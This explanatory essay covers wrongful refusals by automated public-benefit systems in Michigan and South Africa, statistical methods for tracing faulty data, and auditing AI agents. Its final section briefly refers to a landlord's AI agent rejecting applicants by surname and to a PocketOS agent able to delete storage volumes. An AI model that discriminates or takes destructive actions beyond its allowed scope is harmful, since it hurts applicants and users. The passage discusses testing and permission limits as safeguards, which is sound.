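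About 40,000 people had been accused, according to the AI Incident Database, but only about 8,100 were listed as eligible for a share of the settlement. To qualify, they had to have lost wages or other assets on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded people whose money the state had taken only before that date. An equal split would have given each eligible person about 2,500 dollars before lawyers' fees. The University of Michigan (2024) reports that they waited nearly nine years.

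Paying compensation and repairing the system were separate jobs. In December 2023 the agency was still promising to replace its "antiquated Snyder-era technology system", as the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023) puts it. (Rick Snyder was governor when MiDAS went into use.)

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to adults with almost no income. The social security agency, SASSA, checks each applicant against government databases and looks at how much money reached their bank account that month. People it refused could appeal to a tribunal, but the regulations barred evidence they had not submitted with their application. If the unemployment insurance database still listed a man whose benefits had ended, he couldn't submit a letter on appeal proving that they had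 ended.

Two organisations challenged the whole scheme. One of them, the Institute for Economic Justice, says that 79 grant applicants supported the case with affidavits. The High Court in Pretoria ruled for the organisations on 23 January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) notes that both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The government had wanted applicants to keep their own entries up to date, which the judge called absurd because the databases belong to the government. The bank check was also faulty because it treated every deposit as income, including money held for somebody else.

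The judge declared both checks invalid and corrected the rule on appeals by deleting the word "not" from "may not submit any evidence". The order also allowed applications in person, limited "income" to regular earnings, and gave the government four months to plan how to raise the grant and pay approved applicants on time. Between 10% and 15% of approved applicants were going unpaid each month.

The government had conceded that the appeal was too narrow and argued that a wider one would correct wrongful refusals. This would have been the easiest remedy, but the judge replied that the delay between applying and appealing would be too long for these applicants. A wider appeal would also have left the next applicant facing the same faulty databases.

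Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026) reports the arguments in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. Jason Brickhill, for the organisations, said that people lodge a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them, although some sources suggest that database errors wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants. Counsel for the social development department replied that only an online system can reach 15 million people a month, and that payments would stop if the court made the department redesign its checks.

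American insurers reverse about four in five contested refusals, and the South African tribunal reverses about one in a hundred. But a tribunal that may not look at new evidence will seldom discover that a database is wrong, so the fact that it upholds about 99% of contested refusals is weak evidence that they were accurate. The 33% is uncertain too. One estimate before the High Court, from a 2021 research report, was that the system had rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That is the share of eligible people who were rejected, not the share of refusals that were wrong.

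The Treasury objects to the cost. allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* reports the Treasury's estimate as up to 139 billion rand a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rise. That figure is a reason for judges to be careful about ordering a bigger grant, but a weaker reason to keep refusing people because of an out-of-date database when they qualify under the existing limit.

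The court had still not ruled in late November 2026. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the department is holding back a permanent replacement for the grant until the court rules. The government is contesting the High Court's orders instead of carrying them out (Sowetan, *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant*, 2026), so applicants who won in January 2025 have waited almost two years for the changes.

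### From one wrong entry to everyone it affected

Suppose a woman wins an appeal because a database still listed her as receiving unemployment benefits that had ended 14 months earlier. After paying her what it owes, the agency should find out whether a clerk mistyped her entry or the database had stopped recording when benefits end. A typing error may affect only her, but the database failure would affect everyone whose benefits ended after it began.

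With proper decision records, the agency can list every refusal since that date that used the database. Say there are 200,000. It reruns them without the entry and finds that 50,000 people would still have been refused because of some other fact. The other 150,000 would not have been refused without the entry.

Many of the 150,000 refusals were correct, because those people really were receiving benefits. The agency could check a random sample of 400 against fresh payment records. If 140 of those entries are false, the rate is 35%, with a margin of error of about five points, so the fault probably led the agency to wrongly deny grants to between 45,000 and 60,000 people. The sample would help the agency estimate the size of the problem and decide whether to stop using the database at once, but it would still have to check all 150,000 refusals to find the other victims.

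The agency should do this without waiting for the people affected to apply. Where payment records settle the question, it can reverse the refusal and pay the arrears. Where they don't, it should write to the person, say which entry caused the refusal and ask whether it was right. The agency should also tell other offices that copied the data, or someone may be refused a student grant next year because of the same entry.

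All of this depends on a record of which database each decision relied on and when the agency consulted it. If the file contains only "means test failed", the agency can't separate the 150,000 from everyone else it refused. It would have to reopen far more cases or leave people to find the error for themselves.

### What the safeguards cost

An operator can suspend a decision while someone challenges it. This costs little when the decision takes money away, as in Michigan, because the state could have collected later from anyone who lost, except those who had spent the money. It costs more when the decision refuses money. If South Africa paid the grant to everyone with a pending appeal, and each appeal took a month, a million appeals would cost 370 million rand. More people would then appeal just to get paid, and the agency would recover little from those who lost. A reasonable compromise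 might be to pay only people who identify a specific error in their appeal, such as an outdated entry.

Suspension can also help the operator. The South African government has kept its system running during its own appeal, and the delay has harmed applicants. A court could reduce that harm by letting the easily reversed parts of its order, such as accepting new evidence on appeal, take effect at once.

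Putting the burden of proof on the operator makes sense where the operator holds the evidence. A person accused of fraud by MiDAS would have struggled to prove a calculation wrong without seeing it. But an agency can't always prove that a stranger has no hidden income, so a strict rule would make it pay some people who don't qualify. Courts may also resist. UA.News' *South African court overturns ruling against Drakenstein municipality* describes a housing case in which the same appeal court said a lower court had made the state justify itself before the applicants had set out clear facts. The grant applicants can answer this objection better, because Twala treated their affidavits about database errors as uncontradicted. A fair rule would ask the objector for a concrete sign of error, then require the operator to show that the decision was right.

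Group complaints let people share the cost of a lawyer and an expert, and they expose patterns that no single file contains. But members' claims often differ, and a lawyer who can settle for 8,100 people with simple claims may leave behind thousands whose claims are older or harder to prove. A reviewer can limit this risk by first letting the group establish the common fault, such as the failed update, and then deciding what each person lost.

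Reopening past cases takes staff time and upsets people who relied on the old result. The letting agency can't evict a tenant just because it should have chosen the musician, so it may owe the musician money or the next suitable flat instead. Old records may also be gone. But an agency that could search six years of claims for fraud, as Michigan's did, has a weak case for saying that it's impractical to look as far back for its own mistakes.

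An agency can also use reversals to detect faulty data sources. Suppose reviewers normally reverse 10% of appeals, and the agency tracks 200 sources, each with 100 appeals a month. Auditing every source with at least 16 reversals in a month would catch bad sources early, but chance alone would cause about eight false alarms a month. Raising the threshold to 20 would cut these to about one every two or three months, but would miss milder faults.

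That alarm would rarely have sounded in South Africa, where the tribunal reversed almost nothing. An operator could also avoid an audit by upholding its own bad decisions. It would be safer to also count complaints that name the same source, whether or not they succeeded, and to check a random sample of uncontested decisions. Outsiders also need figures detailed enough to reveal a cluster. American insurers don't have to publish appeal results by type of treatment, so an insurer could wrongly refuse every request for a certain scan and still report a respectable average. The government began a pilot this year to collect more detailed data on prior authorization and, according to KFF, expects to extend the requirement to all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027.

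### Confirming a fix in a language model

After the agency repairs its unemployment database, it can rerun the old cases and see which results change. The landlord's AI agent is harder to repair because the source of the fault may be unclear. It could be an instruction the landlord wrote, which he can delete in a minute, or a pattern the model learned in training, which only the developer can change. Telling the agent to ignore surnames may help, but it could still respond to a birthplace or a language listed on the application. If the fault came from training, other landlords' agents that use the same model have it too, so the complaint has to reach the developer.

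Confirming that a fault has gone also takes far more testing than finding it. Suppose an auditor submits test applications under foreign and local surnames, and the agent rejects 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. For rejection rates near one half, the number of applications needed in each group for a margin of error $m$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{m^2}.$$

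About 200 applications in each group give a margin of error of ten points, which is enough to establish a gap of 20. To show that the repaired agent's gap is below two points, the auditor would need about 4,800 in each group, even if the measured gap were zero. Submitting each file under both surnames would reduce the number needed if the agent usually decides both copies the same way. As in any audit, the developer shouldn't see the test files beforehand.

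The auditor should run the new test on the old model as well. If the old model passes, the test can't detect the fault, so a pass by the new model doesn't show that the fault was fixed. This requires the developer to keep the old version available, which OpenAI had not done for METR's investigators.

A clean result covers only the version and instructions the auditor tested. The developer may release a new version a month later, and retraining that removes one fault can introduce another. The landlord could stay on the approved version, but he would miss later improvements and the developer may eventually withdraw it. Otherwise somebody has to repeat and pay for the test with each update. The test should compare decisions, because retraining may teach the agent to write fairer letters while it keeps rejecting the same people.

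Some faults can be fixed outside the model, and these fixes are much easier to confirm. PocketOS could remove the agent's permission to delete storage volumes, then use the agent's credentials to order a deletion on a disposable copy and see whether the server refuses. The agent would be less useful, since a person would have to carry out legitimate deletions. But PocketOS would need to repeat the check only when someone changed the permissions, not each time Anthropic released a new model.
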